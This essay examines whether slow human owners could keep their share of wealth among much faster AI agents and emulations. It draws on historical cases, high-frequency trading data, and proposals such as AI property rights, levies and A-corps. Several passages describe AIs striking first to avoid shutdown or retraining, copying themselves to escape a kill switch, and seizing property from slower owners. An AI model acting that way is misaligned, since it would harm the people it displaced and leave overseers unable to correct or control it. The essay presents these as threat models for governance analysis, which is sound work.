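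Barnett and colleagues write for Mechanize, a company that wants to automate all work as soon as possible, so they have an interest in an optimistic answer. But the example shows that a small minority of the workforce can keep most of the benefits of an economy that it couldn't run by itself.

The state is the main protection Qatari citizens have. It owns the gas, decides who may live in the country and almost never gives migrants citizenship. A migrant who loses the right to stay has to go home, and another worker can take the job. Qatar is a monarchy, so citizens don't control the state by voting, but the ruling family shares their nationality and relies on their loyalty. Small rich states also need protection from outsiders. When Iraq invaded Kuwait in 1990, Kuwaitis got their country back because a much stronger coalition fought for it.

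Migrant workers are weaker rivals than fast agents would be. Most come for a few years, send their wages to families abroad and leave. They don't run the army or write the laws. If Qatar's migrants did both, and thought 1,000 times faster than its citizens, the citizens' pensions would look much less secure. Gas also protects the citizens, because migrants can't create another gas field by working. Workers can build more computers, so owning computers doesn't give the same protection, though owning the land and energy that computers need might.

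Barnett and colleagues also point to people in rich countries who are too old, too young or too ill to work. Public social spending there rose from less than 10% of national income in the early 20th century to between 15% and 35% in the 21st. People who no longer work have gained a larger claim on output as economies grew. But pensioners vote, and almost every worker expects to become a pensioner. A trading program has no such incentive to support biological people. Hanson's ems might have a better one, since many of them would eventually slow down and retire.

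### Slow investors among very fast traders

Financial markets are the one place where people already own property alongside far faster agents. Human traders handled most transactions until the 1990s. Computers now handle nearly all of them, and the fastest firms compete over millionths of a second.

One way fast traders make money is latency arbitrage. Suppose a firm offers to sell a share for £100, and news from another market makes the share worth £101. The firm will try to cancel its offer, while others try to buy at £100 before it can. Everyone sees the same news, so whoever acts first gets the pound.

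For years nobody could measure how much this cost, because ordinary market data record only the winners. Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2021), in *Quantifying the high-frequency trading "arms race"*, obtained every message between traders and the London Stock Exchange over 43 trading days in 2015, about 2.2 billion messages. These included failed attempts to buy or cancel, so the researchers could see who had lost each race.

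The average share in the FTSE 100, an index of Britain's largest companies, had 537 races a day, or about one a minute. The winner most often beat the first loser by five to ten microseconds. A person takes about a fifth of a second to react to a signal, which is at least 20,000 times as long. Races made up about 22% of trading by value in these shares, and six firms won 82% of the races. They did about 80% of the buying and selling against existing offers in races but had posted only 42% of those offers, so on balance they took money from slower traders.

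Each race was worth about £2. Together, races cost investors about 0.005% of the value of what they traded outside races. Aquilina and colleagues extrapolate to estimate that races produce profits of about $5 billion a year across the world's stock markets, with a range of $2.3 billion to $8.4 billion. They conclude that ordinary households needn't worry about this when saving for retirement.

An investor's loss depends on how often she trades. In the table, the assumed cost is half a basis point for each purchase and each sale.

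| How often she replaces her whole portfolio | Cost a year, as a share of her wealth | Share lost after a century |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Once in 20 years | 0.0005% | 0.05% |
| Once a year | 0.01% | 1% |
| Once a month | 0.12% | 11% |
| Every trading day | 2.5% | 92% |

Fast traders can profit only from those who trade with them, and an index fund trades rarely, mainly when the index changes or savers add or withdraw money. Most of its return comes from the companies' profits, which belong to whoever holds the shares, however slowly they think. Before costs, all investors together earn the market return, and a fund that owns the whole market earns that same return minus its small costs.

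Slow investors have even gained from automation overall. Aquilina and colleagues note that trading became clearly cheaper as computers replaced people. The losers were the human traders whose work the computers took over. Hanson's model predicts this difference between slow workers and slow owners.

But high-frequency traders have only a narrow advantage. They react to prices quickly, while people still found the companies, run them and own the trading firms. Each year, the profits from races to trade first equal about 0.005% of the value of the world's stock markets, far too little to compound into a dominant share. The market data can't show how slow investors would do if fast agents also founded the best new companies and kept them private.

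### Slowing the race down

An exchange can remove most of the reward for speed by changing how it handles orders. Most exchanges process orders one at a time as they arrive, so someone always comes first, even if only by a microsecond. In a frequent batch auction, the exchange collects all orders that arrive within a short interval, say a tenth of a second, and matches them at a single price.

In the earlier example, the firm offering the share at £100 would usually have time to cancel before the auction. If it didn't, the buyers would bid against each other, pushing the price towards £101, and the extra pound would go to the slow seller. A ten-microsecond lead would still help if the news arrived in the last ten microseconds before the auction, but with auctions every tenth of a second, that would happen only about once in 10,000 times. Aquilina and colleagues estimate that ending latency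 arbitrage would reduce investors' cost of trading by 17%.

A speed bump delays some or all orders by a fixed time, which is 350 microseconds on the US exchange IEX. Delaying everyone equally wouldn't change who comes first, so a speed bump has to exempt something. IEX updates the prices of certain orders without delay, before fast traders can reach them. Other designs delay attempts to take an existing offer but let the firm that made the offer cancel at once.

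No human could read a price in 350 microseconds, let alone respond to it. Speed bumps protect slower machines from faster ones, and people benefit because the slower machines can offer them better prices. A delay long enough to directly protect someone acting at human speed would have to last minutes or days, and it would also slow down a great deal of useful business.

Regulators haven't agreed on whether to require either method. Most investors lose too little to notice, while a few fast firms and others who profit from the race earn billions of dollars a year from the present rules and have a strong reason to defend them.

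### Speed, law and joining the other side

Across these cases, the speed of the rivals hardly predicts how much the owners lost.

| Owners | Were the rivals faster thinkers? | Did the rivals control the law? | Could the owners switch to new assets? | What happened to their share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Native Americans, 1887–1934 | No | Yes | Rarely | Lost about two-thirds of their land |
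| British peers since 1914 | No | Increasingly | Yes | Fell sharply, but they stayed rich |
| Rich families in Florence | No | At times | Yes | Nearly all of their lead disappeared |
| Qatari citizens | No | No | Yes, through the state | Held |
| Index investors | Yes, more than 20,000 times | No | Yes, automatically | Almost unaffected by races |

The investors lost almost nothing to the fastest rivals, while Native Americans lost most of their land to people who thought no faster than they did. Control of the law seems to matter most, especially when the law can single out one group's property. The ability to switch assets comes next, since peers who had depended on farm rents in 1870 could own shares in factories by 1920. But the right to sell isn't enough. Many owners of allotted land sold it to pay taxes and debts and had nothing left to invest.

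Five cases are too few to prove this, and none of them combines a large advantage in speed with control of the law. High-frequency traders answer to human regulators, and the settlers and politicians who took Native land worked at human speed. Fast agents that ran courts and governments would have both advantages. We could then learn little from the cases of Qatar's citizens and index investors, because each group relies on a state that its faster or more numerous counterparts don't control.

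Both sides were also human. A US government report condemned allotment in 1928, and Congress ended it in 1934, although Native Americans were well under 1% of the population and many had only recently become citizens. They needed help from outsiders who could understand what had happened to them and vote to stop it. A slow minority among fast agents might find similar allies, but only if some of those agents cared about that minority.

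Even successful resistance took years. The three Coeur d'Alene owners began refusing their patents in 1916 and won on appeal in 1923. For rivals running at 1,000 times human speed, a legal fight of that length would last 7,000 subjective years.

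## Property rights: would faster agents respect them

If slow owners no longer control the law, their property is safe only while faster agents have their own reasons to leave it alone. Hanson thinks they would leave it alone. He compares the fear that uploads might refuse to repay their loans and seize everyone else's capital to the fear that our children might refuse to repay student loans or to pay for Social Security, the American state pension.

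Workers today could rob pensioners, who are fewer and weaker and mostly produce nothing. But workers' own savings and houses depend on the same courts and contracts, and a government that cancels one group's claims can cancel another's. Hanson similarly argues that if short people killed all the tall people tonight, the blond people might be next, and "who knows where it would all end?" Short people also have tall friends. Most societies contain many groups that could take over by force if their members could coordinate, yet revolts are rare.

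Violence is more common between groups that live apart, such as neighbouring nations, or slaves and their owners. Hanson therefore wants uploads to live and work among ordinary people, and borrow, lend and sell through the same institutions. He thinks it would be unwise to banish them to space or the sea, tax them especially heavily or treat them as property. In a footnote he extends this to any AI capable of wanting to revolt.

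### Slow, few and unproductive

Taking one group's property frightens other owners only if they could be next. If red-haired people lost their property, short people couldn't be sure they were safe, because hair colour and height are both arbitrary grounds. "Owners who think at human speed and do no work" is a much clearer category. A trading program falls outside it and could take those owners' property without endangering its own, just as settlers took Native American land knowing that their own was safe. Today's workers also have parents who are pensioners, which gives them a reason to protect pensioners' property that a trading program lacks.

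Slow owners may be safer when they hold a small share of wealth. Suppose that seizing their property, and the mistrust that follows, would destroy a tenth of all wealth. If slow owners hold 40%, the seizure raises the fast agents' holdings from 60% of the original total to 90%. If slow owners hold 3%, it lowers the fast agents' holdings from 97% to 90%. The most dangerous time is therefore early, when slow owners still hold most of the wealth and fast agents already do most of the work. The protection from holding a small share could weaken, because some of the damage would come from the slow owners' resistance, and they may become less able to resist. A small group of fast agents might also profit from a seizure that made fast agents as a whole poorer.

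Integration is the hardest of Hanson's conditions to meet. For a mind running at 1,000 times human speed, a five-minute chat with a biological person lasts three and a half days. Few friendships would survive that, so the groups would drift apart even without laws separating them. They could still share a financial system, since a fast company can have slow shareholders it never talks to. But that might not protect the slow shareholders' property, since tenants have sometimes resisted paying rent to absentee landlords with whom they shared a legal system.

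### Bostrom's doubts about free exchange

Bostrom asks whether a free market would protect eudaemonic agents, and first gives the argument that it would. People who value music and friendship can pay for them with their own money, and governments today don't tax investment to encourage people to enjoy themselves. Eudaemonic agents could likewise invest in joyless, efficient businesses and spend the returns on living well.

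Bostrom's first doubt is about enforcement. More efficient agents might rob eudaemonic ones in a coup, in many small attacks, or by influencing governments to pass unfair laws. Eudaemonic agents could steal too, but Bostrom expects them to lose more than they gain because they would be less productive. If net losses from theft reduced their share by only half a percent a year, they would lose half of it in about 140 years. Even perfectly enforced property rights wouldn't cover most of space, which has no owner yet.

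Bostrom doesn't assume that eudaemonic agents would lose an open war. Each side might include both kinds of agent, and advanced minds might be able to prove, perhaps by letting others scan them, that they were permanently committed to an alliance. Eudaemonic agents who joined the winning side early enough could then be safe forever. Slow owners would need something to offer such an alliance, most obviously hardware, so they would get better terms while they still had plenty of it.

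Bostrom also doubts that the owners' values would last. Property law protects owners even if their character changes completely. If an em edits itself until it cares only about expansion, or leaves its machines to a copy that does, the human-descended share shrinks without anyone breaking the law.

The last doubt is about public goods, which benefit people whether or not they have paid. Suppose a million people would each pay $100 to ensure that eudaemonic agents still exist in the distant future, and a conservation fund could do it for $10 each. Everyone would be better off if they all paid. But if one person's $10 raises the fund's chance of success by one in a million, contributing is worth only a hundredth of a cent to her, so she spends the money on something else. This problem is worse for future generations than for people already alive, who have a selfish reason to pay for their own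 hardware.

### Losing property lawfully

Fast agents could take slow owners' property without breaking any laws, through taxes, which is how many owners of allotted land lost theirs. A flat takes up room that could hold a few dozen server racks, and a land tax based on the most profitable use would charge its owner as if the racks were there. A tax on energy or raw materials could similarly burden anyone with a body to feed and house.

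A person with a broad portfolio might be able to pay the tax on her home, because her investments would grow with the economy. If the tax rose faster than her investments, she could sell the home for a high price and move, as long as somewhere affordable was left. Someone whose only asset was the home would have to leave sooner.

Even a tax that has the same rate for everyone and doesn't mention slow owners can reduce their share of wealth. Suppose slow owners hold half of all wealth, and both groups would otherwise grow equally fast. The government takes 2% of everyone's wealth each year and spends it on networks and research that benefit only fast agents. The slow owners' share then falls by 2% of its value each year, from 50% to 18% after 50 years.

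*Liberalism Forever* (2026) is more optimistic. It argues that the usual arguments for markets and democracy largely survive transformative AI and the settlement of space, and that democracies could still commit themselves to peaceful redistribution. Slow owners could rely on that redistribution only if their votes still counted. Hanson noted in 1994 that "one man, one vote" might need substantial modification once people could copy themselves. Giving every copy a vote would let anyone with enough hardware create a majority, while denying copies the vote would leave most of the workforce with no say in government, which is close to the kind of segregation he warned against.

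Owners may not need a vote to keep their property rights. Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, point out that US courts enforce the contracts of foreign companies and of immigrants who can't vote in federal elections. Few governments tax these groups so heavily that their property rights become worthless, because that would destroy the benefits of trading with them. But this incentive protects slow owners less if they have little to trade.

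### From fighting to trading

Salib and Goldstein, a law professor and a philosopher, focus mainly on AIs that have their own goals and are powerful enough to threaten humanity but not certain to win. Today such an AI would be the property of the company that made it. The company would want to switch it off or retrain it, because it would see any hardware the AI used for its own goals as wasted. The police and courts would side with the company. The AI could foresee this, and would have a strong reason to strike first.

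The model is a game in which humans and AIs can each "attack" the other side or "ignore" it, which means leaving it alone. For humans, attacking includes shutting the AIs down or retraining them. For the AIs, it means doing anything that permanently stops humans from pursuing their goals.

| | Humans attack | Humans ignore |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **AIs attack** | 1,000 each | AIs 5,000, humans 0 |
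| **AIs ignore** | AIs 0, humans 5,000 | 3,000 each |

If humans ignore the AIs, the AIs get 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by ignoring. If humans attack, the AIs get 1,000 by attacking and nothing by ignoring. Attacking is better for the AIs either way, and humans face the same payoffs. Both sides therefore attack and get 1,000 each, although they would have had 3,000 each if both had ignored the other. This is a prisoner's dilemma. The numbers are arbitrary, and any others in the same order would give the same result.

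A legal right not to be switched off wouldn't reliably help. In one version of the game, it moves a payoff of 1,500 from humans to AIs that obey, and the AIs stop attacking. But if a successful attack is worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, no transfer works. The AIs need more than 1,000 to make obedience worthwhile, which leaves humans with less than the 3,000 they would get by ignoring the AIs. AIs would also doubt that humans would keep honouring a right that reduced their own payoff so much.

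Salib and Goldstein propose that AIs should be able to make contracts, own property and sue people who harm them. A contract not to start a war would be useless, since the winner could abolish the courts. But an ordinary contract to swap computing time for a vaccine is small enough for a court to enforce, and both sides gain from it. In their model, each trade is worth 3 to each side. After 1,667 trades, each side has gained 5,001, more than it could have got from a successful surprise attack.

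| | Humans attack | Humans trade |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **AIs attack** | 1,000 each | AIs 5,000, humans 0 |
| **AIs trade** | AIs 0, humans 5,000 | More than 5,000 each |

Each side now does best by trading if the other trades, but still does best by attacking if the other attacks, so each needs some assurance about the other. Salib and Goldstein suggest granting the rights early, before AIs are dangerous, as a costly signal that humans intend to cooperate. They cite evidence that trade reduces violence between people. For example, Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims have historically traded have less religious conflict today.

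The model leaves out impatience. Salib and Goldstein say that including it would generally just require more trades, but for a sufficiently impatient trader no number of trades is enough. Endless trades worth 3 each add up to more than 5,000 only if each counts for at least 99.94% as much as the one before. With one trade a day, a trader can discount the future by up to about 20% a year and still reach that total. An AI that runs at 1,000 times human speed and discounts by 1% per subjective year would value the whole series at only about 110, and would attack. Selection might eventually remove fast minds this impatient, but a war could happen before then.

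### Would AIs with property soon own everything?

The trades that keep the peace could reduce the human share of computation. In one of Salib and Goldstein's examples, humans give AIs computing power in return for a cancer cure. After enough trades like this, AIs would own the computers. Salib and Goldstein accept that trade in resources can keep the peace only until the resources have changed hands. Humans could keep their share by renting out the computers instead, if they reinvested enough of the rent.

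Their main answer to the worry about AIs owning everything is that human work could stay valuable for a long time. In their example, Alice, a tax lawyer who bills $1,000 an hour, could do her own tax return in half an hour, but she would lose $500 in fees. Betty takes an hour and charges $300, so Alice hires Betty even though Betty is slower. Likewise, an AI whose goal is to find prime numbers might be better than people at everything, including maintaining servers. If it was short of chips, it might still pay people to maintain the servers so that it could use every chip to look for primes.

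The argument from comparative advantage fails if workers need the resource the AI is short of. If that resource is energy, Salib and Goldstein expect the AI to do the work itself, seize the world's power supply and let people "starve in the dark". They hope a powerful AI would solve its energy shortage, perhaps with fusion, and then run short of chips instead. Emulations, unlike biological people, need advanced chips to live, so an emulation repairing the servers would use some of the hardware the AI was trying to save. Comparative advantage therefore gives biological people some protection and emulations very little.

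Salib and Goldstein would also attach duties to the rights. AIs couldn't improve their own abilities without human oversight, buy weapons or invest in political influence. They might have to report how they used their computing power, and would have no right to copy themselves freely. Penalties would depend on how far an offence moved an AI towards being too powerful to govern, even if it had done no harm yet. These duties restrict how AIs use their wealth but don't cap how much they can own.

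Windfall Trust's *AI Rights for Human Flourishing*, which summarises a companion paper, addresses inequality more directly by proposing to tax large fortunes, whoever owns them, and redistribute the money. It also argues that AIs would work harder and invent more if they could keep some of what they produced, and cites an estimate that abolishing serfdom raised Russia's total output by nearly 18%. In its example, AIs with rights end up consuming half of all resources, but people are still better off once the economy is more than twice as large as it would otherwise have been.

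If AI rights raised growth by one percentage point a year and the AIs' share stayed at half, people would break even after about 70 years. If the AIs' share rose to 99%, the economy would have to be 100 times larger than it would have been without those rights for people to break even. Faster growth gives people a reason to accept a smaller share, but the argument includes no mechanism to keep that share from shrinking further. Taxation could do that if someone were able to collect the tax from agents who owned nearly everything.

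### Is a peaceful decline acceptable?

Matthew Barnett, who co-wrote the Mechanize essay about Qatar, wouldn't mind if the human share became very small, as long as it happened peacefully, with humans losing most of their relative wealth, status and power but keeping their rights and a good standard of living. He doesn't count an outcome as peaceful if AIs steal people's wealth or make the planet uninhabitable. He expects AIs to add so much to the economy that people could retire comfortably, much as many aristocrats stayed rich after industrialists overtook them.

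Barnett argues that what a mind is made of shouldn't matter morally. We let children grow up, acquire legal freedoms and become more powerful than their parents. He asks us to imagine people whose parents genetically engineer them only to serve, and whose preferences are forcibly rewritten if they develop a harmless wish to collect paperclips. Most of us would find this horrifying, and he thinks we should feel the same about many plans for controlling advanced AI.

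The comparison is a strong reason not to mistreat AIs that have minds like ours, but a weaker reason to let them take over most of the world's resources, because a child can't make a million copies of itself. The comparison also depends on what AIs' minds are like. Barnett expects advanced AIs to have rich preferences and probably consciousness, whereas Bostrom thinks the winners of an unrestrained competition might have neither. If they have neither, a peaceful decline would leave almost all hardware running for nobody's benefit.

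The peace may also not last. Barnett argues that as a group gets weaker, it becomes easier to destroy but others have less reason to destroy it, and notes that hunter-gatherers hardly ever stand in anyone's way. But people drive wild animals out of forests without ill will, because they want the land. People who own little and need land, water and a breathable atmosphere could be displaced in the same way.

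Bargaining between unequal sides can also produce a peaceful outcome hard to distinguish from robbery. Salib and Goldstein give the example of a war that destroys 20% of everything and that each side has an even chance of winning. Each can expect 40% from fighting, so both prefer any peaceful division that gives each more than 40%. If the slow side instead had only a 1% chance of winning, it could expect 0.8% from a war and the fast side 79.2%, so both would prefer any deal that left the slow side with between 0.8% and 20.8%. Slow owners who started with half could lose most of it without any fighting. Barnett's definition rules out theft, but the fast side would probably decide whether this counted as theft or a hard bargain.

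### The law in late 2026

As of late 2026, no country appears to let an AI own property in its own name. Salib and Goldstein write that under present law, AIs have neither rights nor duties and belong to whoever made them. The owner can copy, change or delete an AI and keeps everything it earns. An AI can't enforce a promise made to it.

Some American states have tried to prevent this from changing. Idaho in 2022, North Dakota in 2023 and Utah in 2024 passed laws excluding AI from legal personhood, and a bill introduced in Ohio in 2025 would expressly forbid AI systems from owning property. In 2017 the European Parliament suggested that the most advanced robots might eventually have a status as "electronic persons", but by 2020 it wanted the law to make clear that AI systems have no legal personality.

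Companies are the most likely way around these rules, because a company can already own property, sign contracts and sue. But Delaware, where many large American companies are registered, requires every director to be a natural person. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) proposes a new type of company, the "A-corp", that AIs would run and identifiable humans would own. The owner would give an AI manager a secure digital certificate, and the company could sell an asset or sign a contract only with that certificate. The manager could pass limited permissions on to other AIs.

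The proposal is meant to make AIs accountable. When a swarm of temporary copies causes harm, it may be impossible to tell which of them did it or whom they were working for. An A-corp would have a human owner to hold responsible and assets for a court to seize. Arbel and colleagues expect AI managers to obey the law to protect those assets, because the managers would need money and computing power for almost any goal. A-corps that gave control to the wrong AIs would waste their resources and go out of business.

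The surviving companies would then generally pursue the goals of their top AI managers, as Arbel and colleagues say. The human owners' goals might be quite different. An A-corp that reinvested everything for 50 years would count towards the human share on paper, but its owner would have received nothing. Whether she really owned the hardware would depend on whether she could replace the manager or demand a dividend, and whether she understood the business well enough to know when to do so.

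### What a ban on AI ownership would do

If AIs can't own anything, a fortune that an AI makes belongs to a person or a company. An effective ban on AIs owning property would therefore close the most direct route by which wealth could leave human hands. The ban would matter most for AIs that found successful firms, since ordinary AI workers would earn little more than they cost to run.

But an AI banned from owning property could still control it through a trust or company whose human owner signed whatever the AI recommended. The ban would also leave AIs that have their own goals with nothing to lose by attacking, which Salib and Goldstein consider the most dangerous position. And it would treat minds as property, which Hanson warned against. These objections matter much less if AIs turn out to be obedient, because an obedient AI wouldn't mind owning nothing.

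A badly written ban on AI ownership could reduce the human-descended share, because an emulation is a computer program and a judge might apply the ban to it. If a woman had her brain scanned at death, her estate would pass to her heirs, and her emulation would start out owning nothing and might itself belong to the company that ran it. An exception for emulations would need a reliable way to tell them from AIs that merely imitate a person, or any AI could claim to be an emulation of someone who had died.

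A ban would also have to cover most of the world. Suppose countries with 90% of all hardware adopted one and the rest let AIs own what they earned. If Windfall Trust is right, AI ownership speeds up growth. If hardware grew five percentage points a year faster in the countries without a ban, the two groups would have equal amounts after about 44 years.

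## Governance and design: changing what competition rewards

Property rights can protect what slow owners already have, but their share still shrinks if everyone else's holdings grow faster. Preventing this requires narrowing the gap in growth rates or continually moving wealth from fast-growing owners to slow ones. Bostrom calls this modifying the fitness function, which means changing the rules that decide which types gain copies and resources. He argues that laws and customs already help to decide who is fit, so this would not be propping up the unfit. Society would not have to reshape the whole economy, because many agents without eudaemonic traits are harmless or useful, as other species are to people today. Only those that reduce the total room for eudaemonic agents are a threat.

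### A levy that holds a share

Banning outsourcing is the crudest way to stop uploads from becoming mindless outsourcers, and it would be expensive because hired modules would do many jobs best. Bostrom prefers to tax outsourcing and subsidise whole minds. Suppose a module does a job for $60 and a whole mind charges $100. A $20 tax on the module and a $20 subsidy for the mind bring both prices to $80, so the mind can compete. If a module does another job for $10, it is still much cheaper than the mind after the tax and subsidy, so the economy keeps its largest gains from outsourcing.

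A levy can also protect a share of wealth directly. As before, let the slow group hold H, growing at rate h, and everyone else hold F, growing at rate f. The gap is g = f − h, and the slow group's share is s. Each year a government takes a fraction τ of F and gives it to the slow group, which invests it. F then grows at f − τ, and H grows at h + τF/H. The share stays constant if the two rates are equal:

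h + τF/H = f − τ, so τ(1 + F/H) = g.

Since 1 + F/H is the total divided by H, which is 1/s, the levy is

τ = s × g.

Holding a 10% share against a gap of five points therefore costs the fast group 0.5% of its holdings a year.

| Share to hold | Levy if the gap is 1 point | 5 points | 40 points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 0.01% | 0.05% | 0.4% |
| 10% | 0.1% | 0.5% | 4% |
| 50% | 0.5% | 2.5% | 20% |

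A slow group can keep a small share of total wealth through small transfers from a fast group, unless the gap between their growth rates is enormous. If the fast group's wealth doubled every month, as output does in Hanson's em economy, and the slow group's didn't grow, keeping the slow group's share at 10% would require transferring about 7% of the fast group's wealth to it every month.

The levy also slows total growth, because it moves wealth to people who earn less on it or spend more of it. Suppose the slow group starts with 10% of all wealth, and its wealth grows at 2% a year while everyone else's grows at 7%. After a century without a levy, total wealth is 988 times its starting level and the slow group's is 7 times. With the levy, both are 665 times their starting levels, which leaves total wealth a third lower than it would have been and the slow group's about 90 times as large.

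The formula assumes that the slow group invests everything it receives. If the group spends half, the levy in this example has to rise from 0.5% to about 0.9%. If it spends everything, the levy has to be 5%, because the levy then works only by slowing the fast group down.

Growiec and colleagues compare a universal basic income, a regular cash payment to everyone, with universal basic capital, which gives everyone a claim on income-producing assets. A basic income paid for by a capital tax makes incomes more equal, but its weakness is that the same people still own the capital and have a reason to lobby for payments that grow more slowly than their profits. Basic capital changes who owns the assets, and people's holdings rise in value as the assets do. But they say the equalising effect would collapse if people could sell or accumulate these holdings.

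How much revenue a tax raises, and for how long, also depends on what is taxed. A "token tax" on the output of AI models might raise a lot at first. In the framework of Growiec and colleagues, it becomes irrelevant once software is abundant and hardware is the bottleneck, because hardware then earns nearly all the income. Taxes on computers and robots keep raising revenue for longer. Owners can't avoid a land tax by moving their land abroad, but natural resources currently earn less than 5% of income. Consumption taxes work during the transition but could fail later if AI uses much of the economy's output for purposes other than human consumption.

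### A reserved claim, and who controls it

A government could reserve a fixed fraction of all new hardware for humans, so that it wouldn't need to estimate the growth gap. Suppose a human trust starts with 10% of all hardware, and the law gives it 10% of every net addition that anyone makes. If its members replace worn-out machines before they spend any of the returns, the trust will still have 10% after any amount of growth.

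Builders would have an incentive to hand over their worst machines. If the trust received a tenth of all chips but they were half as fast as average, the trust would have only about 5% of the computation. The law would therefore have to measure computing power, and someone would have to keep updating the measure as designs changed. Builders could also move to a country without the rule.

Owning machines on paper also does people little good if somebody else decides what the machines do. Trammell and Ho (2026), in *Controlling the capital after AGI*, rank the main proposals by how much control they give citizens. With a basic income, citizens' only control is their vote for politicians, who can tax and regulate firms only within their territory. A sovereign wealth fund can also vote as a shareholder, and it collects dividends wherever the firm moves. Basic capital gives those votes and dividends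 to citizens directly. Citizens would have the most control if each owned machines with a "kill switch" that could redirect them, turn them off or destroy them. People could then withhold machines as workers withhold labour in a strike.

Trammell and Ho use the switch to illustrate a principle, and warn that a bad design would be very risky. A fast program could also escape before its owner acts. If the owner takes one minute to decide, a program running at 1,000 times human speed has the equivalent of almost 17 hours to copy itself to another machine. A machine that shut down unless its owner regularly renewed permission would be harder to escape from. But AIs that expect humans to switch them off may have a reason to attack first, as in Salib and Goldstein's game.

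Weaker forms of control might still be enough. Trammell and Ho observe that when a rich person cheats on his taxes, other taxpayers fund the courts that make him pay. A similar arrangement among machine owners could sustain payments to unproductive people indefinitely. However, the owners could end it by renegotiating among themselves, and the recipients would have no say.

### Limits on building and copying

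The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* (2026), a scenario meant as a recommendation rather than a prediction, combines a limit on growth with an endowment. Countries would confine AI-run industry to closely monitored zones and let the production of robots and computing hardware grow no more than fourfold a year. Companies would bid for permits to build, and the revenue would fund a "Citizen's Dividend". A review, *Plan A by AI 2040*, quotes a US limit for 2032 of 80 million robots and 5 billion chips as powerful as Nvidia's H100, with robot permits costing about $200,000 each. The reviewer thinks that price is too low and expects the limit on robots to be the hardest part to negotiate.

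In the scenario, according to Rodriguez and Cox, only 8% of Americans have jobs by 2036–37, yet people's material needs are more than met. World output grows about 200-fold during the 2030s, and so does the average person's real wealth. Since the population hardly changes, the human share holds steady. The dividend is the main reason it does, because a limit on building doesn't determine who owns what gets built.

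A limit mainly gives people more time, because if some new wealth goes to newcomers, the original owners' share falls with each doubling, however long the doubling takes. Hanson's economy doubles 24 times in two years. If hardware quadrupled every year and wealth grew with it, 24 doublings would take 12 years, which is long enough to hold several elections and decide a court case.

Enforcement might have to extend to home computers. *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* argues that nobody today could secretly assemble 5% to 10% of the world's consumer computers for a forbidden project. But if consumer hardware production looked likely to double, supporters of the regulation would limit it too, redesign the chips so that they couldn't train AI, or both.

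Any payment per person also needs a limit on copying. If a fund paid equal dividends to eight billion people and one emulation, and the emulation doubled its numbers every month, its copies would outnumber everyone else after 33 months and collect more than half the money. The copies wouldn't need much hardware, since each costs almost nothing to run at base speed. Bostrom expects any guaranteed income scheme for uploads to go bankrupt very quickly if they can copy themselves freely. The fund could instead pay each original person one dividend to divide among all their copies, or anyone who makes a copy could be required to give it enough capital to live on. Both rules require a register of who descends from whom and a way to find unregistered copies.

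### Forbidden values and unclaimed stars

Taxes work badly against agents with locust-like values, because they value consuming resources for its own sake. Carlsmith therefore considers stronger measures. Governments could ban the creation of such agents, or enforce limits on reproduction, growth, new technology, military power and the settlement of space. He finds this frightening, and compares it to the myth of Cronus, who ate his children because a prophecy said they would overthrow him.

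A ban on a few kinds of values would leave more freedom than a limit on everyone's growth. At Carlsmith's talk, an audience member suggested allowing any values except those of locusts. Carlsmith agreed that the problem gets easier if only a narrow range of values is dangerous, but he would first want to check every other way good values might be a handicap.

Evasion can also undermine a ban more than a tax. If 1% of the fast group's wealth escapes a levy, the slow group still gets 99% of the money. If one lineage escapes a ban on settling space and nobody can catch it, it may claim every star it reaches first. Bostrom suggests giving each colonist a fundamental desire to obey a few basic laws, including one that requires it to give its descendants the same desire. The required checks would become stricter as technology improved, so that the chance of defection approached zero. He adds that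 a world power could postpone wide expansion until it knew how to do this.

The stricter checks are essential because the risk adds up over generations. If each colony had a one-in-a-million chance of founding a disobedient colony, a civilisation with a billion colonies could expect about a thousand disobedient ones. Even one could eventually lead to disobedient colonies outnumbering the rest if it spread faster than they did.

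### Separate economies for agents

People could also keep fast agents' trading partly separate from their own. *Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) uses "sandbox economy" to mean a set of markets in which AI agents trade with each other, and "permeability" to mean how much that economy and the human economy can affect each other. Tomašev and colleagues expect a vast and highly permeable agent economy to emerge by accident unless somebody designs a different one.

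Tomašev and colleagues worry mainly that a crash among AI agents could spread to human businesses, as automated trading is thought to have caused a sudden collapse in US share prices in the "flash crash" of 2010. They suggest giving agents their own currency, with regulators and some human oversight at the points where agents exchange it for ordinary money. They want the separation to be partial, because a market that nothing could enter or leave would be useless. The exchange would slow what crosses between the two economies, much as a speed bump slows orders within one market.

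A restricted exchange might also help people keep a share of computation, though Tomašev and colleagues don't propose it for that. If agents could use their currency to buy at most 1% of human-owned hardware a year, people would still have about 60% of their machines after 50 years, however rich the agents became in their own markets. But if agents could build new machines inside the sandbox, people's share would shrink anyway, so the restriction would have to cover construction too.

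Tomašev and colleagues also propose giving every user's agent the same starting budget to bid for computing time, data and tools. The idea comes from the philosopher Ronald Dworkin, who judged such an auction by whether anyone would prefer someone else's purchases to their own. More capable agents would still bid better each month, but their lead wouldn't compound if budgets expired and everyone received a new one monthly. This works only for rented resources, because an agent that bought hardware outright would still own it when the next budget arrived.

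No single company or country controls how permeable the boundary is. Each would gain by giving its own agents easier access to human markets, and together they could remove the boundary without anyone deciding to. Separation also conflicts with Hanson's advice to let digital minds live and invest among people.

### How much can slow minds change?

The slow minds could also try to become faster. Biological people would first have to become emulations, which nobody can yet do. An emulation could then speed up at a cost roughly proportional to its speed. At 1,000 times human speed, it could supervise an equally fast delegate in real time, but it would still need to save as much as its rivals. It might also add modules for arithmetic, language or investment until it matched its rivals at those tasks, but Bostrom's scenario in which minds outsource their functions until nothing conscious remains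 begins the same way.

He suggests a safeguard he calls a safety pact. Before changing yourself, you give agents you trust the power to reverse the change if they think your earlier self would have disapproved of the result. An upload could give this power to a copy of itself.

How well the original values survive depends largely on which copy judges new versions. Suppose an overseer accepts any new version that keeps at least 95% of the overseer's own values, and each accepted version oversees the next. After 20 steps, as little as 36% of the original values may remain, and after 50 steps, 8%. If the stored original judges every version, at least 95% of its values always remain. But then a mind from the distant past can veto anything its descendants learn, and the result resembles the "fossilized world" that Bostrom wants to avoid.

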